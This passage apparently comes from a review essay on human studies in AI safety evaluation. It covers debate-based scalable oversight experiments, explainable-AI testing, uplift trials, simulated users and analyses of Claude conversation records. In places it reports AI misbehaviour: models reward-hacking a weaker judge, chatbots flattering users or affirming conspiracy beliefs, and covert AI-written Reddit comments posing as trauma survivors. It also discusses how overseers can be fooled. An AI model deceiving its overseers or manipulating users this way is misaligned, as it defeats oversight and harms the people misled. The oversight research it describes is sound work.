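The reply also does not justify experiments on people who have not agreed to take part. In 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

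The researchers said that the question was important, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

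Research ethics sometimes allows studies without consent. According to an interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), such a study must carry no more risk than daily life, it must address a question that no other method can answer, and the knowledge gained must justify it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. For research within a community, they need permission from whoever is responsible for that community, in this case the moderators.

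The Reddit experiment fails at least two of these conditions. The interviewee thinks it probably could not be classified as low-risk because it used a fake trauma therapist, and people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. The researchers also never asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

Another method would probably have worked too. Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI persuasion with people who had consented, and limited what they could guess by not telling them whether their partner was human. The Reddit experiment could add realism, since its subjects had come to argue about opinions they cared about and not to earn a fee. But this benefit was largely lost. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and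 the ethics committee planned stricter reviews.

Consent makes studies less realistic in two ways. People who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention or try to please the researchers, and people who would never volunteer are missing. Researchers can reduce the first problem by asking for consent but explaining the study's exact purpose only afterwards. They can do little about the second, which matters because people who distrust chatbots too much to join a study may also be harder to persuade.

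A study that hides its purpose should end with a debriefing, in which researchers explain what they concealed and correct any false beliefs they created. Akbulut and colleagues had told participants about charities, funds and supplements that did not exist, so they showed them an explanatory video and made them pass a quiz on it. Because the products were invented, participants could not go on to buy a useless supplement, but the researchers also had to forbid them to leave the browser window and check, as a sceptical customer would. Debriefing also prevents researchers from learning how long a false belief would have lasted.

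Longer trials also need a stopping rule, which sets out in advance when researchers will withdraw a participant or end the study, for example if a participant reports thoughts of suicide or one arm becomes much lonelier than another. Because the rule is meant to prevent the worst outcomes, researchers will rarely observe them. The regular check-ups may also help participants, since someone asks how they are, which doesn't happen for ordinary chatbot users.

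Researchers can also exclude people who seem especially vulnerable, such as children or anyone with a recent mental health crisis. This reduces realism more than any other protection, because it removes the people the public worries about most. A finding that a companion chatbot did not harm healthy adults would be little evidence of how it would affect a suicidal teenager. A company that cites such a trial as evidence of safety should say whom the trial excluded.

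Researchers could study vulnerable people who already use a chatbot heavily, without adding to their exposure, by randomly giving some of them a less flattering version or help with using it less. If those people then felt better than the others, that would be evidence that the original version was harming them. The first option is feasible, since Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral version by removing flattery that GPT-4o would otherwise have produced. Such a trial could not show what happens when someone first starts using a chatbot, and it would need careful supervision in case participants felt worse when their usual chatbot changed.

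## Whether oversight and explanation methods must be tested on people

A safety claim also depends on people when a developer relies on them as part of the safeguard. Raters reward good behaviour during training, staff check a model's work, and clinicians are supposed to overrule bad advice. If these people make mistakes, the safeguard can fail even when the software works as intended.

### Human error inside the method

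AI is commonly trained on people's judgements of which answers or actions are better. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that an advanced system trained this way may give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways people don't notice, because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and cannot work through very long problems. They argued that AI safety research had neglected this risk. How often it would happen depends on human psychology, so they wanted experiments on people before advanced systems existed.

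Their main example is debate, a method for supervising AI on questions that people cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and developers train the systems to win. If the question is where someone should go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know either point beforehand. The hope is that an honest debater can expose an opponent's lies, so that telling the truth becomes the best way to win.

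Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing abilities and prejudices. A judge who can follow a good argument may reach conclusions they could never have reached alone, but if the judge is prejudiced, the debaters will learn to exploit that. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

The models of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. Testing the debaters alone would not have revealed this problem. Irving and Askell solved it in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

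The participants whom researchers call judges in these experiments are the subjects being studied. The researchers already know the correct answer and use each verdict to measure how well the person judged.

### Debate experiments with human judges

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people about long passages they had not read in full. Participants saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by people who knew the passage, but the arguments did not help. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

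Debate worked much better when debaters could prove part of what they said. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see, and a tool marked quotations that came from the story. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and answers. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the best 21, so untrained people might do worse.

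More recent experiments have tested people who start with false beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Before and after three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% overall, and by about seven points in each half.

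*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the judges held a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again.

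All three teams also tested consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign. The assigned answer is correct about half the time.

| Study | Accuracy without and with debate | Accuracy without and with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, 88% | 60%, 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63%, 70% | 61%, 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41%, 58% | 51%, 49% |

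Debate did better than the adviser in each study, but the adviser is a weak baseline because someone who always believed it would be right only half the time, and real assistants are usually more reliable. Even an unreliable assistant can help people a lot when it is not arguing for an assigned answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who simply chatted with such an assistant did substantially better than either the model or people alone.

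The comparison does show how vulnerable people are to a single persuasive adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of participants who were initially right kept their answer after a wrong adviser contradicted them. A safeguard that relies on a person to resist a mistaken or dishonest model would often have failed in this situation. An opposing adviser made such reversals rarer, at least among people with mainstream views.

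Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than their title suggests. Their judges started below 50%, so anyone who became confused and guessed would have improved on average, which could explain about half of the 16-point gain. Judging by the percentages, only about 90 people judged debates individually and about 80 heard the adviser. With groups that small, a final score of 58% is not clearly better than guessing or the adviser group's 49%. The score was higher, at 65%, when the study combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to the confident ones. Letting judges discuss a debate did not improve the score.

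### AI models as judges

Human judges are expensive (Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of their time), so many researchers have used AI models instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), for example, used models as "stand-ins for human judges" in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In that study, debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task, including mathematics and coding. But this is evidence about human oversight only if people and models respond to debates in similar ways.

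Studies that tested both human and AI judges have had inconsistent results. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate helped both kinds of judge, but people scored 12 points higher than the AI judges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people were right 70.1% of the time, ordinary AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs 78.5%.

In Carro and colleagues' study, the effect of debate on accuracy depended on the model. When the researchers gave the models no beliefs to imitate, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though possibly by chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. A team that tested debate only on Gemma might have abandoned a method that helps people.

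Carro and colleagues think debate had little to add because the stronger models already knew most of the answers from their training data. This is plausible, and it is a general problem with using models in place of human judges. A model that already knows the answer is a poor substitute for a person who doesn't, even if it is a useful judge in practice.

In some recent work, though, the AI judge is the intended overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the stronger model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. When a second AI criticised its answers, the judge stayed accurate and the trained model solved more problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats debate mainly as a way to produce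 training rewards. These claims are about how models behave with each other, so researchers can check them against known answers without recruiting anyone. They would need human judges only to claim that people judging the same debates would be equally hard to fool.

### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

Explainable AI is research into methods that show people why a model reached a result. Such a method can be a safeguard if it helps users notice when the model is wrong. That depends on how users respond to it, but researchers often measure something easier.

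Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared two common shortcuts for evaluating AI explanations with a test of the real decision. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a simulated AI's explanation of whether its fat content exceeded a certain level. The explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

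In the first experiment, 183 people were told the fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, here meaning an artificial exercise rather than a safe substitute for a dangerous activity. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates by 62% to 38%, while people who made the decisions themselves preferred the ingredient lists by 63% to 37% and trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, the people making decisions gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates. A developer who chose the explanation that real users preferred would therefore have chosen the one that left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists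 took more effort to check, so people accepted the AI's recommendation.

Explanations improved people's overall accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, although judging photographs of food with a simulated AI is very different from working in a hospital or a control room.

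Few papers on explainable AI report any test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable or interpretable AI or similar terms. A narrower search for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" left 253 papers, which the team read. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the rest had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

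The true share is probably higher, because the narrower search omitted "user study", the usual name for such a test. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten user studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five papers evaluated a method with users. That may be a better estimate for papers that propose new methods, but it is still low for a field meant to make AI understandable.

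Many of the tests they did find were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. Given Buçinca and colleagues' findings, a favorable answer is weak evidence that the explanation would help anyone catch a mistake.

### Weak debaters today, stronger ones later

A serious objection to all these experiments is that today's judges, tasks and models may reveal little about supervising much more capable systems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes several tasks common in oversight research, such as grade-school mathematics, as arguably unrepresentative of the hard problems that will need human oversight. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard only because the topics were unfamiliar, and did not require long chains of reasoning. Their debaters also argued for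 statements that the researchers had assigned, whereas a hostile system could look for the falsehood its judge was most likely to believe.

There is some evidence that oversight gets harder as systems improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested it in four games, including debate, and in each one the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger. The persuasion experiments described earlier are also worrying because participants were poor at sensing false claims, though they heard only one side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that more skilled debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more skilled single advisers made them less accurate.

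Irving and Askell anticipated the objection. They mainly feared that a method would pass an experiment and later fail, for instance because human debaters lie less fluently than a trained AI would. They expected comparisons between methods to stay valid longer than absolute scores, and thought failures would be more informative than successes, since supervision should only get harder. But the two debate failures of 2022 were followed by a success with longer debates and verified quotations, which suggests some caution even about failures. Those two were evidence against a particular format rather than against debate in general.

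Human studies can reject or improve a particular design, but a good result does not show that the design will work with systems that nobody has built yet. Replacing the human judges with AI does not solve this problem, because the debaters are still today's models. Irving and Askell argued for starting early because "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That is a little too confident, since people who have used chatbots for years may trust them differently, but human judgement will probably change more slowly than the models.

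### Where no person has to understand

Another objection is that much of this work no longer involves human understanding. Suh and colleagues concede that some researchers use explanations to discover scientific principles or to learn how a system works, and that specialists can check those findings directly. They believe such work makes up a small part of the field.

Other methods pass their results to a program. Suppose a monitor reads a model's internal activity and blocks a reply whenever it detects a pattern associated with deception. Its developer needs to know how many deceptive replies it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Neither figure depends on whether a person could understand the pattern, so requiring a user study would waste money.

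If the monitor alerts an employee who decides what to do, human evidence is needed again, because the developer has to show that employees recognise serious alerts and act on them. In the Kenyan clinics, officers often only partly followed even the AI's most serious alerts, which a test of the alerts alone would not have shown. As AI takes over more routine checking, the remaining reviewers may see only the rare cases it could not settle, so studies of how they handle ordinary cases will be less informative.

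Researchers also need human evidence when they can't look up the answer to a question. For example, an AI judge's verdict on whether a policy is fair is harder to check than its verdict on a mathematics problem. If the developer's standard is what people would conclude after careful thought, researchers have to study whether a debate brings people closer to that conclusion or only makes them more certain of what they already believed.

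## The objection that human studies are too slow, and the proposed substitutes

A developer who accepts that a safety claim needs evidence about people may still be unable to get that evidence in time. In Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, for example, participants worked from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers gave the AI arm GPT-5 on 7 August, when more than two thirds of the sessions were over, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last week. Hong and colleagues' paper on the trial is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which no participant had used, and had published an uplift ratio for it.

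The trial also took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, with each attending 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions on average. The researchers paid them by the hour. At an assumed wage of $20, that would be about $450,000 before bonuses, staff, equipment and materials. Skilled participants cost more. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

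But participants account for only part of the delay. The laboratory work lasted 58 days, and the paper is dated 180 days after it ended. In that time the researchers analysed the data and wrote up the results, and an advisory board considered whether publishing them was safe. The team could presumably have given a developer or a government the main result, a comparison of nine successes among 153 people, much sooner. Many human studies are also far shorter. The persuasion experiments used conversations of about 14 minutes, and the trial of flattering chatbots lasted three weeks. The objection is strongest for long physical tasks and for psychological harms that build up slowly.

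### Too late, altered on the way, or out of date

People who call human studies too slow may mean that the result arrives after the release decision, that the model changes during the study, or that the result soon stops applying. These complaints need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

A late result is a problem only if a decision depends on it. No release decision depended on the Active Site trial, which tested models that were already public. Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4, by contrast, contributed to the company's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. A small study of a written task can evidently fit into a release schedule, though small studies are also more likely to miss a real effect.

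Researchers can save time by preparing before the model exists. They can write the tasks, obtain ethical approval and screen a standing pool of participants. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also proposed a shared library of tasks, so that each team would not have to invent its own. A standing pool works less well for studies of novices, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice. Even people who have never taken part can become more skilled with AI while they wait. One interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for a person new to generative AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

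Another way to save time is to run a study only when a model's benchmark score crosses a threshold. This reduces the number of studies but doesn't make any of them shorter. If developers set the threshold at the score where they expect danger, the study will start when they already need its result. To have the result in time, they would have to set the threshold lower and accept some unnecessary studies.

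A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few customers or with tight restrictions, and then use the study to decide whether to widen access. That decision can wait longer than the launch. Waiting costs the company revenue, however, and a competitor may not wait. Staged release also fails for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back.

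The second complaint, that the model changes during the study, is peculiar to AI, since drug companies don't change a pill partway through a trial without telling the doctors. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had stayed the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues point out that if an update reaches some participants before others, differences between them may come from the update. If it reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same time, the comparison with the other arm remains fair, but the study no longer measures the effect of a single model.

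Active Site's trial was of the latter kind, since it measured the effect of access to whatever models three companies offered that summer. The researchers introduced the tasks at different times, so participants may have had better models for the later tasks.

Developers can solve this problem by keeping a fixed version of the model, including its filters and hidden instructions, available until the study ends. Outside researchers cannot do that without the developer's help. Keeping the version fixed also makes the result outdated sooner, because ordinary users will move to newer models while participants stay with the old one.

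The remaining complaint is that results expire. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study did not include some other model, as though researchers could rerun the study like a benchmark. Another said that the same people would perform differently six months later simply because they would be more used to AI.

Some results stay valid longer than others. A finding of little uplift becomes less reassuring with each more capable model. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models avoid several mistakes that had misled participants in Active Site's trial, so nobody can safely apply the trial's result to those models. A finding of large uplift should hold for later models unless they are less helpful or have better safeguards. The success rate of people without AI may stay valid even longer, since it does not depend on any model.

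Even that rate will change as AI becomes part of ordinary software. Researchers might instead compare each new model with the previous one, but one interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which every step looks small while the total keeps growing. If five successive models each had a success rate 25% higher than the previous model's, the rate would roughly triple.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest studying why an AI helps people as well as how much. It might supply facts they lack, speed up work they could already do, or propose approaches they would not have considered. Such an explanation could still apply to later models. For instance, if users of a medical chatbot fail because they leave out symptoms, a later model whose only improvement is more medical knowledge will probably not help them much.

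Even with all these improvements, developers would release more models than researchers could study, so researchers have proposed several cheaper kinds of evidence to cover the rest.

### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

Instead of repeating full studies, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the equation introduced earlier to forecast a new model's uplift ratio from its benchmark scores, with weights estimated from past human studies. They would use different benchmarks for different dangers. A forecast for biology might combine graduate-level exams with a test of how reliably the model follows instructions, while one for hacking might combine tests of general programming and of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

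Their review of published evaluations supplies only nine ratios for estimating the weights, and seven of them come from Anthropic:

| Model | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Reconstructing a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 and 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none | 1.97 |

The other two ratios are RAND's 0.94 and OpenAI's 1.15, which come from different tasks and older models. All nine concern biology. The review includes a cybersecurity study with 62 volunteers, but it yielded no ratio, so nobody could use the review to estimate weights for hacking.

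Claude Sonnet 3.7 has two ratios for planning, 2.1 and 1.5, because Anthropic reported on that task in two system cards. A model has only one score on each benchmark, so the equation gives only one forecast for it and cannot match both ratios, whatever the weights. The difference may be due to chance, since some trials of this kind were very small. But the review found no sample sizes for any of the seven ratios, so an analyst would not know which of the two to trust more.

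Restricting the data to one task doesn't help. The virus task has only three ratios. An equation with two benchmarks and a constant has three unknowns, so barring coincidences it will fit three points perfectly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to the task. A perfect fit would therefore be no evidence that the forecast works. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations for each weight, so even an equation with two benchmarks would need about 20 comparable ratios.

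Researchers could collect the data more efficiently by testing many models in one experiment. Merali's study of office work, for example, produced results that can be compared across 13 models. A similar study of a safe biology task would be expensive, but it would supply more usable data than all the existing literature. The study might also show that the forecast cannot work, since better models hardly improved the quality of people's work in Merali's study.

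More data would only partly fix two further weaknesses in the forecast. New models usually score higher than those in the earlier studies, so the forecast has to extend a trend beyond the evidence for it. And once several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, differences in their scores can no longer show which of them helps people more. Human studies would still be necessary to estimate the weights and to check whether they still held. If they kept holding, developers could run far fewer trials, but for now the equation is a research proposal, and nobody should use it to clear a model for release.

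### Simulated users

Testers can give a simulated user a goal, let it talk to the system and record whether the system meets that goal. They can run thousands of such conversations without recruiting anyone and get results in hours.

It is hard to know whether real people would behave the way simulated users do. In the British study of medical advice, simulated patients did much better than real people. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce, but more evidence has appeared since. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap, with the simulators missing some human behaviors and adding others that people don't show.

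A more detailed comparison comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people online to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Each person dealt with an AI customer-service agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. GPT-4o, one of the 31, differed from people in several ways:

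| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might begin by saying only that they needed help with a return. Simulators were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions for the role.

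The team combined such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, it takes the rate among simulated users, M, and the rate among people, H, and computes

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where min(M, H) is the smaller of the two. Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's rate of polite messages would score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages four groups of behaviours with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0. When the team compared groups of people with one another, they scored 92.7.

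More capable models did not reliably make better simulators. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving one simulator a description of how people differ from it. Some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, and they mention earlier work in which simulators given profiles of particular users agreed better with human ratings, so better instructions may still help.

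The index is a rough measure because it weights its six parts equally and detects politeness or doubt by matching words. It also compares overall rates, so a simulator could score well without reproducing the few unusual users who matter most for safety. The difference in success rates is easier to interpret, but the human customers were also playing a role. Someone who had really lost the money they spent on a flight might be less patient, so the true gap could be larger.

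An overcooperative simulator makes a system that is meant to help look safer than it is. For a dangerous task, it might overstate uplift, because it would give the model every relevant detail and a novice would not. A cautious developer might accept an overestimate, but the simulator could also understate uplift, because real attackers can be more persistent than a polite simulator and may find a way to use the system that it never tries.

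Simulation is least useful when the harm is a change in the user. A simulated user can show that a chatbot starts to flatter after 20 messages, but it cannot become lonely. A tester can ask it how lonely the conversation would make someone, but the answer is a prediction that can only be confirmed by studying people. The models in Zhou and colleagues' study were poor at a simpler version of this task. They often rated the quality of conversations more favourably than people did, and GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale.

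Zhou and colleagues would keep simulators for broad comparisons between systems. People would then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and researchers would report whether the systems' ranking stayed the same. Paskov and colleagues describe using AI agents to try out a planned study and expose badly designed tasks before people take part. Both uses reduce the number of participants researchers need, but a simulated result is still not evidence about people by itself.

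### Records of real conversations

Companies already hold records of how millions of people use their systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

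A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each type of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated factors that could make harm more likely, including emotional attachment and treating the AI as an authority. Another step grouped and summarised similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

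The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the AI told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential for any type of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

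The rate of 0.076% means about 1,100 conversations in this sample, and a trial would probably miss cases this rare. The records also show what people do when no researcher has given them a task. They are better evidence than an experiment for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

They are much weaker evidence of harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships because of beliefs the AI had endorsed. Others sent messages the AI had written and immediately regretted it. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because many people would never return to the chat to report what happened.

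The records have no comparison group, so they cannot show what a person would have done without Claude. Someone convinced that relatives are spying on them might have left the family anyway, or might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum. The records also cover one conversation at a time, so a dependence that grows over months may not show up.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models might have behaved worse, but users might also have come to trust Claude more, or a different sort of user might have begun to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right. An experiment that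 randomly assigned people to the old or new model could have separated the first explanation from the others.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that treated high ratings as a sign of safety would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The automatic ratings add some uncertainty. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a person's rating, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Anthropic also used its own model to judge its own product. It published the rating instructions, so other companies can repeat the analysis on their own systems.

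Records also exist only once people are using a system, so they cannot inform a first release, although records from one version can help a developer decide what to test in the next. They may be most useful for choosing which people and topics human studies should cover. On this evidence, a trial of Claude's effects on users should concentrate on advice about relationships, and one that used coding tasks would probably find no effect.

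### Tests with an experiment behind them

Once an experiment has shown that a feature of a model's answers affects people, a program can score a new model's answers for that feature and estimate the effect on users.

The persuasion research described earlier comes close to providing such a test. Persuaders who made more factual claims tended to change opinions more, and the AI lost its advantage when the researchers restricted its writing so that it made fewer claims. This is stronger support than a correlation alone. But the restriction also made the AI's replies slower and shorter, so the experiment does not prove that the drop in claims was responsible.

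Rodriguez and colleagues' work on the Active Site transcripts suggests how to build a similar test for biology. They focused on which of 17 DNA pieces participants chose, because nobody could finish the cloning task without choosing correctly and the participants' notebooks showed what they had used. A tester can give every new model the same choice in minutes.

Unlike most benchmarks, the test would cover a step at which real people failed. The trial showed that wrong choices ruined many attempts, but not that a model with the right answer would lead more novices to finish. They might still ask poor questions, ignore the advice or fail at the lab work. One new trial with a better model could test whether more of them finish.

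Testers could make the questions more realistic by sending new models the messages that participants wrote. This would work well for the first message in a conversation. Later messages were replies to the old model's answers, and may make no sense as replies to a different model's.

Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts in which an invented user asked the AI to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed whether each reply encouraged the user to give up their own judgement. A developer could use such prompts to compare versions of a model quickly. However, the researchers did not measure whether people who receive the worse replies end up worse off, so a better score would show that the model's behaviour had improved, but not whether users were better off.

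Even a well-supported link can break. If a developer trains a model to make fewer factual claims, the model might learn to persuade by befriending the user instead. The count would fall while the danger stayed the same or grew. A new human study is therefore most valuable after a major change in the training, the interface or the audience, and a developer can reasonably rely on the substitute test between such changes. Among the substitutes that need no users, this one is probably the best way to make human studies less frequent, although each test needs at least one human study first.

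### Staged release as an experiment

Companies often give a new system to some customers before others. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered these staggered releases a neglected and fairly cheap source of evidence, because companies would do them anyway. If the order is unrelated to the customers' characteristics, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

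Suppose that a company adds a voice to its companion chatbot in one region in March and in another in May. Researchers survey users in both regions before March and again at the end of April. In the first region, the average time that users spend with friends falls from 9.0 to 8.4 hours a week. In the second, which is still waiting, it falls from 8.8 to 8.6. The estimated effect of the voice is the difference between the two changes:

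(8.4 − 9.0) − (8.6 − 8.8) = −0.4 hours a week

Subtracting the change in the second region removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as the weather. The estimate is sound only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Paskov and colleagues mention limits on computing capacity, geography and customer tiers as possible reasons for the order of release. Customer tiers are the most doubtful, because people who pay for early access are probably keener users than other customers. The company can avoid the problem by randomising the order, which turns the release into a randomised trial.

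Paskov and colleagues present this as a proposal and give no worked example. Hua's study of the interruption to Claude Fable 5 used the same reasoning in reverse, with a change the researcher did not arrange. That study could use public records of code. To measure loneliness or false beliefs, a company would have to survey its users, and people who dislike the new feature may stop answering.

The comparison lasts only until the second group gets the system, so it will miss harms that take a year to develop. People in that group can use a competitor's product while they wait, which would make the effect look smaller. Like any comparison between successive versions, it cannot measure the total effect of having a chatbot rather than none.

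A study of this kind is itself a human study, because people use the system and researchers measure what happens to them. It saves the cost of recruitment and, if the company is willing to stop halfway, produces a result before most customers have access. This makes it attractive for ordinary products whose harms are common, mild and reversible. It is unsuitable for assessing the risk of biological attacks or other rare disasters. Attacks are too infrequent to count over a few weeks, and a developer could not responsibly wait for an early customer to carry one out before concluding that the model was dangerous.

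## The objection that human studies are unreliable

Even a study that finishes in time is of little use if nobody can trust its result. Some of the best reasons for distrust come from people who run such studies. Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems that their 16 interviewees had met in 16 studies into nine kinds and collected possible remedies:

| Problem | Validity it threatens | A proposed remedy |
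|---|---|---|
| Tasks that cover only part of the real activity | Construct | Shared libraries of carefully chosen tasks |
| Unclear comparison groups | Construct | Conventions on what the comparison group may use |
| Models that change during the study | Construct, internal | Access to a fixed version |
| Leaks between the groups | Internal | Monitoring, separation and blocked websites |
| Differences in skill with AI | Internal, external | Training, or balancing the groups by experience |
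| Participants' expectations of AI | Internal, external | Assessors who don't know who used AI |
| Participants unlike the people of interest | External | Studies of staged releases to real customers |
| Missing details in reports | External | Fuller reports for selected readers |
| Results that may not apply to other models or times | External | Clearly stated reference points |

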